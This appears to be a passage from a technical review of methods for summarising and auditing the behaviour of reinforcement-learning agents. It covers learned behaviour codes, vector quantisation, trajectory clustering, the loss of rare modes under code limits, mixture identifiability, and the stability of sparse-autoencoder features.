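| MOHBA | 1.3 | 0.17 | 2.4 | 0.16 |

MOHBA predicts actions better than either baseline, by a wide margin in the hill game and a smaller one in the coordination game. Its joint clusters are no tighter than those of the flat autoencoder, which also found the three clusters in the coordination game. A reviewer who only wanted to sort the group's runs could therefore have used the flat autoencoder.

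MOHBA's action loss of 1.3 measures how well its decoder regenerates behaviour from local codes, which the encoder infers separately for each agent, whereas the flat autoencoder's loss of 6.9 measures how well its decoder does so from one joint code for the whole group. Part of the gap may reflect the extra numbers in MOHBA's local codes, since longer codes generally improved reconstruction. An auditor who sorted runs by MOHBA's joint code would want a different test, in which the decoder receives local codes drawn from $p(z^i \mid u)$ instead of ones inferred from the run.

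Omidshafiei and colleagues also tested how much information the joint code holds about properties not used in training. They measured how far apart the three agents were at the end of each run in the hill game, divided the runs into five equal bins, and trained a small network to predict the bin from the joint code alone. The network was correct for 54.27% of held-out runs. The corresponding figure for the group's total return was 60.98%. If the bins hold equal numbers of runs, random guessing would be correct 20% of the time, so the code contains a good deal of information about how far apart the agents end up, although the network still put nearly half the runs in the wrong bin.

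The bins may be part of the problem. Three trained agents on three hills can end up on one, two or three of them, so five bins must split some of these outcomes. The typical runs for both of the top bins had agents on all three hills. A reviewer could run a similar test on any property that can be labelled for a sample of runs. If the codes cannot predict the labels, the audit summary will miss that property, even if its clusters look tidy.

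### Larger bodies, and hide-and-seek

MOHBA also produced readable clusters in simulated bodies that several agents control together. In one task, one agent moves the back leg of a running cheetah and another moves the front leg. The back leg moved similarly in two of the gaits while the front leg moved differently, and the local codes reflected this. In another task, four agents each control one leg of an ant. One cluster with middling returns contained runs in which one agent had learned a decent walking motion while the other three stood still, which one could not have inferred from the score alone.

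The most demanding test used policies that Omidshafiei and colleagues had not trained themselves. OpenAI had released several stages of a hide-and-seek experiment, in which two hiders and two seekers compete among movable boxes and ramps, and people there had labelled each stage by its typical behaviour. Omidshafiei and colleagues recorded 100 runs of each of four saved versions ("running and chasing", "fort building", "ramp use" and "ramp defense"), with agents and objects placed at random. They shuffled the 400 runs together and trained MOHBA without the labels. When they coloured the resulting codes by version, the clusters matched the labels well. In the seekers' codes, the "running and chasing" runs were furthest from the rest. Ramp defence was slightly closer to fort building than to ramp use, perhaps because the seekers have trouble reaching the hiders in both ramp defence and fort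 building. Omidshafiei and colleagues judged the match by looking at the plots, without a score such as the normalised mutual information that Mone and colleagues used.

This is good evidence that the method can find structure in a game where each state has 100 numbers. However, it separates four policies, not the modes of one policy. Each run is labelled by the saved version that produced it, so a run from the fort-building version counts as fort building even if nobody built a fort in it. Any consistent difference between the four networks, including a habit unrelated to forts or ramps, would help produce clusters that match the labels.

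The hill game has the same limitation. The trained agents start from one point and follow deterministic policies, so a finished group has essentially one path. The choice of hill varies between training runs. These codes suit a reviewer who wants to compare successive versions of an agent or find out when its behaviour changed during training. Neither experiment shows whether they would also separate the runs of the simulated car, which chooses left or right under a single policy. It is also not always possible to tell from a pooled record which policies went into it, a problem addressed by theorems about mixtures.

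### Vector quantisation

A single code for the whole run works for a game of 50 steps in which each agent heads for one hill. On a long drive, the simulated car may follow a truck, pull out, overtake, pull in and brake for a junction. One code would have to represent this whole sequence, and two journeys with the same manoeuvres in a different order would probably get different codes. The alternative is to give each moment a code from a fixed list, so that a journey becomes a string such as 3, 3, 3, 7, 7, 1.

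Vector quantisation supplies such a list. The encoder outputs a vector $z_t$ for time step $t$. The codebook contains $N$ learned vectors, $c_1, \dots, c_N$, and the method replaces $z_t$ with the closest of them:

$$q = \arg\min_{i} \lVert z_t - c_i \rVert^2.$$

The decoder receives $c_q$ instead of $z_t$, so its only information about that moment is which entry was chosen. That choice carries at most 4 bits with 16 entries and at most 7 bits with 128.

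Choosing the nearest entry creates a difficulty for training. A tiny change to the encoder's weights usually leaves the choice as it was, so the reconstruction error gives no direction in which to improve them. The standard workaround is to copy the gradient from the decoder's input to the encoder's output, as if the replacement had not happened. The training objective also has to keep the encoder and the codebook close to each other, and it does this with two terms:

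$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{vq}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_t - \mathrm{sg}(c_q) \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathrm{sg}(z_t) - c_q \rVert^2.$$

Here $\mathrm{sg}$, for "stop gradient", means that training treats the quantity as a constant. The two terms always have the same value, but the first pulls the encoder's output towards the chosen entry, while the second pulls the entry towards the encoder's output. An entry therefore drifts to the middle of the vectors assigned to it, much as a cluster centre does in k-means.

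### From codebook entries to behaviours

*Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) uses vector quantisation to divide recorded runs into behaviours. The encoder is a transformer that reads sequences of up to 50 or 60 state-action pairs, with a mask that prevents each position from attending to later ones. The decoder takes the chosen codebook entries and predicts the states that follow. The total loss is the error in these predictions plus a multiple of $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{vq}}$.

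Unlike MOHBA's decoder, which predicts actions, this one predicts states. A future state depends on the world as well as the agent, so an entry may represent something that happens to the agent. For example, one of the behaviours found in Seaquest, an Atari submarine game, is "agent killed".

Individual entries are too fine to serve as behaviours. Each encoder output contains traces of everything earlier in the sequence, so small differences in the past can give the same behaviour a different entry. Rishav and colleagues therefore merge entries by means of a graph. Every entry is a node, and the weight of the link from entry $i$ to entry $j$ is

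$$w_{ij} = \mathrm{Count}(c_i \to c_j) + \lambda\,\lVert c_i - c_j \rVert^2,$$

where the count is how often $j$ directly follows $i$ in the record, normalised. Transitions matter because a behaviour such as overtaking lasts for many steps, so its entries tend to follow each other. Distance matters because entries that represent similar things should lie close together.

The formula printed in the preprint adds the squared distance, so entries that are far apart get a stronger link, which is the opposite of what the second reason requires. This may be a misprint, but anyone rebuilding the method would need a term that decreases with distance.

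Rishav and colleagues then cut the graph where the links are weak. They add the weights in both directions to get a symmetric matrix, $S_{ij} = w_{ij} + w_{ji}$, and compute the Laplacian $L = D - S$, where the diagonal matrix $D$ contains each node's total link weight. If the graph consisted of $k$ pieces with no links between them, $L$ would have $k$ eigenvalues equal to zero. If the pieces are weakly linked, those eigenvalues are small and the next one is noticeably larger. The largest gap between consecutive eigenvalues therefore determines how many behaviours they count. They then group the entries with k-means, using the eigenvectors as coordinates.

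The data determine the number of behaviours, but only after someone has set $\lambda$. Rishav and colleagues chose 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 for their three environments to get clusters that people could interpret. That is sensible, but it means that human judgement enters the process before anyone names the behaviours.

### What the graph found

The recorded runs came from partly trained agents in Seaquest, the simulated cheetah, and a small grid world with a strip of lava and two goals. In the grid world, Rishav and colleagues tried codebooks of 16, 32, 64 and 128 entries. The reconstruction error was nearly the same for all four sizes, so it could not by itself show which was right. The share of entries in use fell as the codebook grew. They chose 16 entries for the grid world and 128 for the cheetah and Seaquest.

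The graph cut usefully reduced the 128 entries to ten behaviours in each of the two larger environments. In the grid world it reduced 16 entries to only 12 behaviours, which would have saved a reviewer little work compared with looking at the entries themselves.

Some of the behaviours are easy to recognise, such as crossing lava, approaching a goal and getting stuck at a wall in the grid world, or filling up with oxygen, moving left and moving right in Seaquest. Others are vague. Three of Seaquest's ten clusters are named "exploration variety". Five of the grid world's twelve involve some sort of exploration, and two more are described as a "transition stage". Rishav and colleagues attribute the many exploration clusters to the partly trained agents, which still explored a lot. This is plausible, but a cluster called "exploration variety" may also contain behaviour that didn't fit in the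 other clusters.

People name the clusters by looking at example sequences, and the names are not always stable. The preprint describes one cheetah cluster as running on the front legs in one passage and on the hind legs in another. Rishav and colleagues also admit that some clusters are hard to verify by eye, and that segmentation becomes less distinct when behaviours overlap or change often. A written label can be wrong even when the segments under it are consistent, so a reviewer needs the examples alongside the label. These problems do not show that the clusters themselves are wrong.

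### Attributing a decision to a behaviour

Once the record is in pieces, Rishav and colleagues use them to explain single decisions. Earlier work had attributed an agent's decision to whole trajectories in its training data, which is awkward when one trajectory contains several behaviours. They first train a policy on the entire dataset. They then train a separate imitator $M_k$ by behavioural cloning on the segments of each behaviour $k$. To explain what the policy does in some state, they ask every imitator what it would do there and select the one that agrees best. For continuous actions such as motor forces, this is the imitator with the smallest mean squared difference. For discrete actions, it is the one with the lowest cross-entropy,

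$$k^* = \arg\min_k \Big(-\sum_j p_j \log p_{k,j}\Big),$$

where $p_j$ is the policy's probability for action $j$ and $p_{k,j}$ is the imitator's.

Suppose the policy of the car behind the truck gives a probability of 0.8 to pulling left and 0.2 to pulling right. An imitator trained on left passes gives 0.9 and 0.1, and one trained on right passes gives 0.2 and 0.8. Their cross-entropies with the policy are 0.54 and 1.33 nats, respectively. The method attributes the decision to passing on the left because that imitator has the lower cross-entropy.

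The answer shows which behaviour a decision resembles but doesn't explain where the decision came from. The formula returns a behaviour even when no imitator agrees well, so a reviewer should also check the size of the smallest error. Two behaviours may call for the same action in a given state, which makes the choice between them nearly arbitrary. Each imitator is also trained only on its own segments. One trained on a submarine taking in oxygen at the surface has little basis for predicting actions near the seabed, yet its prediction there counts as much as any other imitator's.

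The preprint reports that attribution was highly accurate, but supports this with examples, such as shooting sequences in Seaquest being assigned to the shooting cluster, rather than an accuracy figure. In the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Rishav and colleagues cover four environments and claim better fidelity, human preference and cluster coherence than methods that attribute decisions to whole trajectories. These are the right things to measure, but an advantage over whole-trajectory methods doesn't show that an individual attribution is correct, because no environment comes with a record of which behaviour the policy actually learned an action from.

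### Codebook entries that stand for nothing in particular

*The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (Eaton, Balloch and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the entries in a codebook mean something, as people expect of items in a list. The agent was IRIS, which learns a model of how its environment changes from one step to the next. It played Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. IRIS compresses each image of the game into several entries from a codebook of 512.

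After fully training the agent, Eaton and colleagues collected 127,434 steps from 714 episodes. For every entry in use, they applied Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap of the parts of an image that matter most to a chosen part of a network. They cut out the high-valued regions and used a network trained to recognise photographs to turn each cut-out into a vector. If an entry stands for water, its cut-outs should all show water, and their vectors should point in similar directions. The researchers measured consistency as the average cosine similarity between an entry's cut-out vectors and their mean, and used random cut-outs as the baseline.

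Most entries scored little better than random cut-outs. A handful were consistent, including entries for stone, grass, water and the numbers in the agent's inventory. Even among the ten best-scoring entries with enough examples, several had no clear cluster, and some had more than one.

Eaton and colleagues then asked whether combinations of entries might carry meaning. For two pairs that often occurred together, each entry corresponded to very consistent content when its pair appeared. But each pair appeared in only about 0.1% of observations, and one pair appeared only in a single episode, where neighbouring frames look alike anyway.

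The methods may partly explain the negative result. Eaton and colleagues had to discard about 90% of the heatmaps because they were entirely zero. The network used to measure similarity had learned from photographs, and it may be unreliable on small cut-outs from a blocky video game. The scores may therefore underestimate the consistency of some entries. Still, the cut-outs for typical entries also looked mixed to the eye, so the methods are unlikely to explain the whole result.

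The entries in IRIS represent parts of observations, whereas an auditor wants entries that represent parts of behaviour, so the share of meaningful entries in Crafter is weak evidence of the share in Seaquest or on a road. The explanation that Eaton and colleagues give does partly apply to the method of Rishav and colleagues. IRIS learns to rebuild the whole image from a combination of entries, and every encoder output already contains information from the whole image, so nothing in training rewards the network for giving water its own entry. In the method of Rishav and colleagues, the decoder also works from a sequence of entries, and every encoder output contains information from all the earlier steps, so training doesn't reward the network for giving overtaking its own entry either.

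The graph cut fixes only one of the two faults in the Crafter codebook. It can merge several entries that stand for one behaviour, but it cannot split an entry that stands for two. MOHBA avoids spreading one behaviour across neighbouring codes because it gives each agent one local code for the entire run, but as a result it cannot mark where one behaviour ends and the next begins.

The test is easier to apply to other cases than the result. A reviewer could draw random segments from each behaviour, measure how similar they are, and compare that with the similarity of random segments from the whole record. MOHBA's measure of spread covers similarity within a behaviour but has no random baseline. The baseline is needed because segments from one game can look alike whatever code they are assigned.

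### Clustering the policy's own activations

A reviewer who has the policy as well as the logs can skip the autoencoder and cluster the policy's internal activations. *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering* (Remman and Lekkas, 2024) does this for Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a car starts in a valley and has to reach the top of the right-hand hill. If the car lacks the energy to drive straight up, it first has to climb the left-hand hill and roll back. Each time step subtracts one point, so faster runs score higher.

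Remman and Lekkas ran a trained policy from 100 starting states spread over all positions and speeds. At each step they recorded the 64 activations in the network's second-to-last layer. Thirteen dimensions explained 99.9% of the variation, so they compressed the activations to 13 numbers with PaCMAP, a method that tries to keep nearby points close and distant points apart. Then they applied TRACLUS, an algorithm first used on data such as hurricane tracks. It cuts each path where its direction changes sharply and groups the line segments by their distance and angle. They assigned segments that fit no cluster to the nearest one.

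TRACLUS found 17 clusters without the compression and 42 with it. Some of the 17 visibly mixed several ways of driving, while the 42 looked more uniform. Forty-two clusters is a lot for a car whose state is just its position and speed. A reviewer could plot the policy's action for every state on one page, and Remman and Lekkas accept that domain knowledge alone could have revealed the weak spots in such a simple problem. They present the method as a first step towards harder problems.

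Remman and Lekkas named some of the clusters by hand. In one, the car accelerates right to climb straight to the goal. In another, it switches the direction in which it accelerates. Both clusters contained runs with very different outcomes, which Remman and Lekkas took as signs that the policy had misjudged the situation. In one run, the car accelerated right, failed to get up the hill and had to turn back. Forcing it to accelerate left for only the first step raised the return from 17 to 22, a gain of five time steps. In another run, forcing the car to accelerate right for the first three steps raised the return from 37 to 41, a gain of four time steps. Each result comes from a single starting state.

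This approach has an advantage over MOHBA's tests because all the clusters come from one policy. They also come directly from the network under review, without a second model in between. But the policy acted deterministically, so the clusters describe how it handles different situations rather than several ways of handling the same one.

The method also has no decoder, so it cannot turn a cluster's name back into driving behaviour. This matters for the run that failed to climb the hill, which began in the cluster for driving straight to the goal and then did something else. Either the policy made a mistake, as Remman and Lekkas concluded, or the clustering put the run in the wrong group. The better return after the forced action supports the first explanation, but the return would have improved just the same if the run had never belonged in that cluster.

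## How many codes are enough, and which behaviours they lose

In InfoGAIL, the experimenter sets the number of codes. Other methods find the number automatically, but the result still depends on settings that someone chose. A longer list of codes describes the recorded behaviour more precisely but takes longer to review. The person who picks the number usually doesn't realise that it also determines which differences in behaviour the summary leaves out.

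### Code length against reconstruction error

Information theory describes the choice with two quantities. The rate $R$ is the mutual information between code and run. The distortion $D$ is the average error when the decoder rebuilds the run. If the encoder always gives the same run the same code, $R$ is the entropy of the codes, which cannot exceed $\log K$ for $K$ codes. Autoencoders with a penalty on detail, such as MOHBA, minimise some version of

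$$D + \lambda R,$$

where the weight $\lambda$ sets how much error a nat of code length has to save to be worth keeping.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, compared several image autoencoders that control the rate in different ways. One of them, AnnealedVAE, gradually raises the permitted rate during training. The encoder can then learn one source of variation at a time, starting with the one that most reduces the reconstruction error. A behaviour that hardly affects the average error is learned late or never gets a code. Rare behaviours are at a disadvantage because the average weights each behaviour by its frequency.

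### A mode that occurs once in a thousand runs

In an invented example, the simulated car comes up behind the truck and passes on the left in 60% of runs, follows at a safe distance in 30%, follows much too closely in 9.9%, and passes on the hard shoulder in 0.1%. With four codes, the decoder rebuilds every run perfectly, but the reviewer allows only three, so two of the behaviours have to share a code.

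Suppose close following shares a code with safe following. The log-probability that the decoder gives the recorded actions then falls by 2 nats for each close-following run, or $0.099 \times 2 = 0.198$ nats averaged over the whole record. If the hard-shoulder passes share a code with the left passes instead, it falls by 50 nats for each hard-shoulder pass, but these are so rare that the average falls by only $0.001 \times 50 = 0.050$ nats. The second merger lowers the average less, so hard-shoulder passing, the most dangerous behaviour, loses its code and appears in the summary as ordinary left passing.

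A fourth code does not settle the matter if training also penalises code length. Splitting the hard-shoulder runs from the left passes adds

$$-0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.001\ln 0.001 + 0.601\ln 0.601 \approx 0.0074 \text{ nats}$$

to the average code length and saves 0.050 nats of error. A penalty weight above about 6.8 therefore removes the code again.

| Codes | Behaviour without its own code | Code length (nats) | Average error (nats) |
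|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | 0.904 | 0 |
| 3 | hard shoulder | 0.896 | 0.050 |
| 3 | close following | 0.680 | 0.198 |
| 2 | both | 0.673 | 0.248 |

The table also shows that a limit on the number of codes and a penalty on their average length remove different codes. A separate code for close following adds 0.22 nats of length and saves only 0.198 nats of error, so any penalty weight above about 0.9 removes it. With a weight of 1, close following loses its code while the hard shoulder keeps one, because a code that hardly ever occurs adds almost nothing to the average length. A reviewer reads a list with one line per code, however rare, so the limit on the number of codes is the one that matters for an audit, and it removes the rare mode's code first.

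### Codes the decoder ignores

The loss of 50 nats assumes a decoder that commits to one manoeuvre per code. Under the shared code for passing, a more flexible decoder could give the hard shoulder a probability of 1 in 601 at the moment when the car leaves its lane. After that, the recorded state shows where the car is, and the decoder can predict the remaining actions without the code. The loss on each hard-shoulder run is then $\ln 601 \approx 6.4$ nats instead of 50. Together with the tiny loss on left passes, the average comes to 0.0074 nats. A separate code would add exactly that much in length, so any weight above 1 removes it.

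The same trade-off between error and code length can also make codes lose common behaviours. If the decoder can predict the behaviour from the states alone, the codes reduce error by at most as much as they add in length, and training may remove their information until every run has nearly the same code. Machine-learning researchers call this posterior collapse.

Hu, Wang and Du (2025), in *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, had a similar problem when sorting recorded runs by the policy that produced them. In one of their tasks, three policies steer a ball to the same point by different routes and differ only near the start. A single network can imitate all three with a fairly low loss. Neither of the two methods they propose scored above 0.15 on normalised mutual information with the true policies, and for the one they examined, a lower loss did not go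 with a better score. A small reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that the codes mean anything. A reviewer can also give the decoder codes from other runs, and if the error barely rises, the decoder is not using the codes.

### Codebook entries that fall out of use

Some codebook entries can also go unused, which leaves fewer working codes than the codebook contains. Training moves only the chosen entry, so one that starts far from all the encoder's outputs is never chosen and never moves.

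The Centroid-Attracted Autoencoder, one of the two methods that Hu and colleagues propose, uses a penalty to pull each run's vector towards the nearest codebook entry. If nothing counters this penalty, the network can lower it by shrinking all the vectors and entries by the same factor and having the decoder scale them back up. Reconstruction stays the same, but the codebook collapses towards a single point. Hu and colleagues prevent this by rewarding entries for staying apart. The reward raised normalised mutual information from 0.65 to 0.88 on a simulated walking robot and made little difference in their other seven tasks.

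Their other method, Policy-Guided K-means, trains a separate imitator for each cluster and reassigns each run to the imitator that gives it the highest probability. Small clusters tend to disappear, because a network trained on a few runs overfits them and then predicts other runs badly. Starting with more clusters than necessary and merging similar ones afterwards made the method more reliable.

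Sparse autoencoders have the same problem with features that stop firing. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) counts a feature as dead when it hasn't fired for more than 20 consecutive batches of training data. An extra loss term then trains dead features to reconstruct what the active ones miss. The same loss term would suit behaviour codes too, since a merged hard-shoulder run would show up in that remaining error.

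### Too few runs to see a rare mode

All of this assumes that the recorded runs include the rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in 0.1% of runs, the probability that 1,000 independent runs contain no example of it is $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 3,000 runs. One example is hardly enough to learn a code from, and a 95% chance of at least ten requires about 15,700 runs.

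Observing no hard-shoulder passes in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true frequency of up to about 0.3%. An audit summary should therefore state how many runs it covers, because "never observed" is much weaker evidence that a behaviour is rare after 200 runs than after 200,000.

### Ways to keep rare behaviour in the summary

One remedy is to weight runs by their consequences. If training counts each hard-shoulder run as $w$ runs, merging that mode adds $0.05w$ nats to the loss. With three codes, the hard-shoulder mode keeps its code for any $w$ above about 4, and close following loses its code instead. Behaviour frequencies then have to be calculated from the unweighted record. Someone also has to say in advance which consequences matter, for instance by flagging every run in which the car left the carriageway, and codes were attractive because they did not need such a list.

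Targeted sampling instead changes which runs are recorded. Suppose the car uses the hard shoulder in 5% of the runs in which the truck brakes suddenly. Fifty-nine such runs give the reviewer a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, while the same chance would take 3,000 ordinary runs. To recover the overall frequency, the reviewer multiplies the 5% by the share of normal runs in which the truck brakes suddenly, then adds the share in which the car uses the hard shoulder in other situations. The reviewer needs access to the agent and a good guess about which situations to sample.

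The easiest remedy is to report the runs that no code explains. A reviewer can rank all runs by reconstruction error and read the worst ones one by one. In the three-code example, the hard-shoulder runs would top the list, each with an error of 50 nats, even though no code represents them. The list will also include runs that are just noisy, and a decoder that spreads its probability more widely will push the rare runs further down. Still, making the list requires no labels or access to the agent, so there is little reason to leave it out of an audit summary.

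### Whether the codes are unique

Even if the number of codes is right and no rare behaviour is lost, another algorithm, or another run of the same one, might find different codes that explain the recorded behaviour equally well. Locatello and colleagues proved that for one important family of models there are always infinitely many alternatives.

Their theorem concerns disentangled representations, in which each number in the code controls one separate property of the data. Let $z$ be a vector of $d > 1$ numbers whose density factorises, $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$, so that the numbers are independent. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, yet almost everywhere

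$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

In words, every number in the new code depends on every number in the old one, and the two codes have the same statistics.

Suppose a car's driving depends on two independent numbers with standard normal distributions, its preferred speed $z_1$ and its preferred distance $z_2$. Rotating this pair gives $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$, which are also independent and standard normal. A decoder that first undoes the rotation produces exactly the same driving from the new pair, so nobody can tell from a driving record, however long, which pair is the real one. But a reviewer could name "speed" and might struggle to name "speed plus distance".

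The theorem covers arbitrary generative models, but Locatello and colleagues say that real data may have structure that a suitable method could exploit. The theorem requires at least two numbers with a joint density, so it does not apply to a single code that takes only a few separate values. MOHBA's codes are vectors, but their default distribution is a mixture that does not factorise, a case in which Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result but do not prove one. Rotating the codes leaves the distances between them unchanged, so it does not affect a reviewer who looks only at clusters, but it can mislead one who tries to interpret a single coordinate.

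In practice, the solution a model learned depended heavily on chance. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds (starting points for the random numbers used in training). The method alone explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and method and strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% was due to the seed. Reconstruction error and other measures that need no labels did not reliably identify the good models.

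### When a mixture can be recovered

Unlike separate images, trajectories have an order in time, which helps a great deal. If a policy chooses its action from the current state alone, the states in its runs form a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. A record of several behavioural modes is then a mixture of Markov chains, with a hidden label for each run.

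Gupta, Kumar and Vassilvitskii (2016), in *On Mixtures of Markov Chains*, showed that runs of only three states are usually enough to recover such a mixture. With $L$ chains, the probability of seeing state $i$, then $j$, then $k$ is

$$p(i \to j \to k) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} s^\ell_i \, M^\ell(i,j)\, M^\ell(j,k),$$

where $s^\ell_i$ is the probability of starting in state $i$ under chain $\ell$, and $M^\ell$ contains that chain's transition probabilities. Both steps in a run follow the same hidden chain. If there were only one chain, then knowing that the car is right behind the truck would make its earlier position irrelevant to its next one. With several, a car that came up fast may be more likely to pull out, and this dependence reveals the hidden label.

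The solution is unique up to the order of the chains if there are at least twice as many states as chains, every chain has some chance of starting in every state, and the transition matrices satisfy an algebraic condition that fails only in exceptional cases, such as two identical chains. The proof also assumes that the exact probability of every three-state run is known. Real records give only estimates, and the number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows roughly with the cube of the number of states.

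Kausik, Tan and Tewari (2022), in *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs*, give guarantees for finite records and also cover Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends on an action as well as the current state. One main assumption of their theorem is that each run is long compared with the mixing time, the time a process takes to become nearly independent of its starting state. The other is that, for every pair of labels, there is some state and action that runs with either label visit reasonably often, and after which the distribution of the next state differs between the two labels.

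The second assumption creates a problem for audits because it concerns how the environment responds, not what the agent chooses. Two driving styles on the same road face the same physics, so the guarantee for decision processes does not apply to them. A reviewer can avoid this problem by treating each state-action pair as one state of an ordinary Markov chain, so that differences between policies count. The mixing assumption is harder to satisfy, because a run that ends after one overtaking manoeuvre still depends on how it began.

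In a test on a grid of 64 squares, the method of Kausik and colleagues labelled 96.6% of runs correctly, compared with 73.2% for a standard algorithm started from random points. The mixing time was about 25 steps, and clustering errors fell sharply once runs were 60 to 70 steps long. The number of runs the theorem requires grows as $1/f_{\min}^2$, where $f_{\min}$ is the share of runs with the rarest label. It is about 9,800 times larger when that share is 0.1% than when it is 9.9%. Kausik and colleagues call this dependence conservative, so fewer runs may be enough, but the guarantee is weakest for rare behaviours, which an auditor most wants to catch.

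*Variational Markov chain mixtures with automatic component selection* (2024) gives a lower bound on the probability that any algorithm mislabels a run, even when all the chains' parameters are known. The bound depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the chains. For two equally common modes with a divergence of $D$ nats in each direction, it is $\tfrac14 e^{-D}$, which is 15% at half a nat and 3.4% at 2 nats. The divergence is also the average increase in reconstruction loss when one mode's runs are rebuilt with the other mode's decoder. A difference of 2 nats, as with close following, is therefore hard to recognise from a single run, while one of 50 nats is unmistakable. The hard-shoulder mode loses its code because it is rare, even though it would be very easy to recognise.

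### Two equally good ways to sort one record

Hu and colleagues analyse the case where runs are too short for these conditions. They treat each mode as a deterministic policy, so two runs conflict if they contain different actions in the same state. Sorting runs into $K$ groups without conflicts is equivalent to colouring a graph with $K$ colours so that no two linked nodes share a colour. This problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly, and it can have many solutions.

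Their smallest example has two states and two actions. For the car, suppose each run contains one pass, on a straight road or on a bend, and the record contains left and right passes in both places. The runs could be a mixture of "always left" and "always right", or of "left on straights, right on bends" and its reverse. Both explanations reproduce the record perfectly, and if straights and bends are equally common, a run's label under one gives no information about its label under the other. Runs that included passes on both a straight and a bend would settle the question, because they would show which choices occur together.

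The ambiguity also appeared in practice. In one environment, four experts each collected a ball with a particular number, and the balls changed places at random among four fixed positions. Training almost always produced four policies that each went to a fixed position, regardless of which ball was there. Grouping the data by position explained it equally well and was easier for the network to learn. The policies matched the experts' actual rule only when training started from a grouping already close to it.

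### Training again with another seed

One check is to train several times and see which codes reappear. For Policy-Guided K-means, the results varied a lot. Hu and colleagues tested it on four simulated robots, each with a record that mixed behaviour from a mediocre policy and an expert one. A single training run succeeded 85% of the time on the ant, 50% on the cheetah and the walker, and 25% on the hopper. Choosing the run with the best value of the training objective, which requires no labels, raised the hopper's success rate to 80%.

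Researchers have studied repeatability most closely for sparse autoencoders. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines an identifiable autoencoder as one that would learn approximately the same features in every training run on unlimited data, apart from their order and sign. This is a minimum requirement, since features that change from run to run cannot all be the true ones.

By that standard the early results were poor. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity to a feature in the other autoencoder was at least 0.7. The pairs shared 42% of their features on a small language model, Pythia 160M, and 30% on the larger Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds on the small model, about 35% of an autoencoder's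 features still appeared in none of the others. Autoencoders with more features overlapped less. The features that fired least often were the ones that no other autoencoder shared.

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the exercise with 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Longer training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off near 8%.

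Taken together, the unstable features occupied nearly the same region of the activation space in every training run, so they were not simply noise. But each autoencoder divided that region differently, which resembles the rotated speed and distance codes. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 true features lay in a single plane. Individual features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) restates a classical condition that explains why. A description that uses at most $m$ features is unique if the smallest set of linearly dependent features has more than $2m$ members. Any three features in a plane are linearly dependent, so the condition fails once a description may use two features.

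Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features did little damage to the reconstruction or to the language model's predictions, even when they removed four times as many of them to allow for their lower frequency. This is reassuring if the aim is to model the activations well on average, but less so for an audit, because the hard-shoulder code would also have looked dispensable by that test.

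Features can be made more stable, but they may then explain less of the variance in the activations. Autoencoders with an older type of sparsity penalty had under 1% unstable features but explained 83 to 86% of this variance, compared with 89% for the main type. In experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, pooling features from several training runs and keeping those that recurred avoided this loss. A reviewer could adapt this method to behaviour codes by training several encoders and recording the share of them in which each code appears. Rare codes would tend to have low shares, so a low share is a reason to look at the underlying runs before discarding a code.

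A high stability score does not guarantee that a policy follows an expert's rule. Repeated training on the four balls would nearly always have produced the position-based policies, which were perfectly stable but did not match any expert's rule.

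## Codes that steer a frozen policy

Codes learned from a record can explain it perfectly and still follow a different rule from the agent's, as the four-ball policies did. A reviewer who has access to the agent can test a code more directly by making the agent act it out. Longhini and colleagues do this with Behavioral Mode Discovery (BMD), although they aim to train robots rather than audit them. They start with a diffusion policy that has learned several ways of doing a task from demonstrations. Reinforcement learning makes such a policy more successful but often leaves it with only one of those ways. BMD first finds codes for the different ways, then rewards the policy for keeping those ways.

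### Choosing the noise

In these experiments, the diffusion policy refines each draw of random noise into four actions and then draws again. A single draw therefore can't represent a behavioural mode such as "overtaking on the right", which exists only over the whole run. One draw may nudge the simulated car to the right and the next may nudge it back.

BMD connects the draws through a small steering policy $\pi_\psi(w \mid s, z)$, which picks the noise $w$ from the current state $s$ and a code $z$. The method samples a random code at the start of each run and keeps it throughout, so the steering policy can learn to favour the right at every decision. A classifier $q_\phi(z \mid s)$ predicts the code from the states the robot reaches, and the two networks learn together, like InfoGAIL's imitator and its network $Q$.

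Steering this way works only if the initial noise still influences the final action. Longhini and colleagues chose settings under which the frozen policy adds no randomness after the initial noise is drawn. Other settings add fresh noise during refinement, which can erase the effect of the initial noise. A reviewer would have to check that the policy behaves the same under the settings required for steering as in normal use.

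### Why the classifier looks at states

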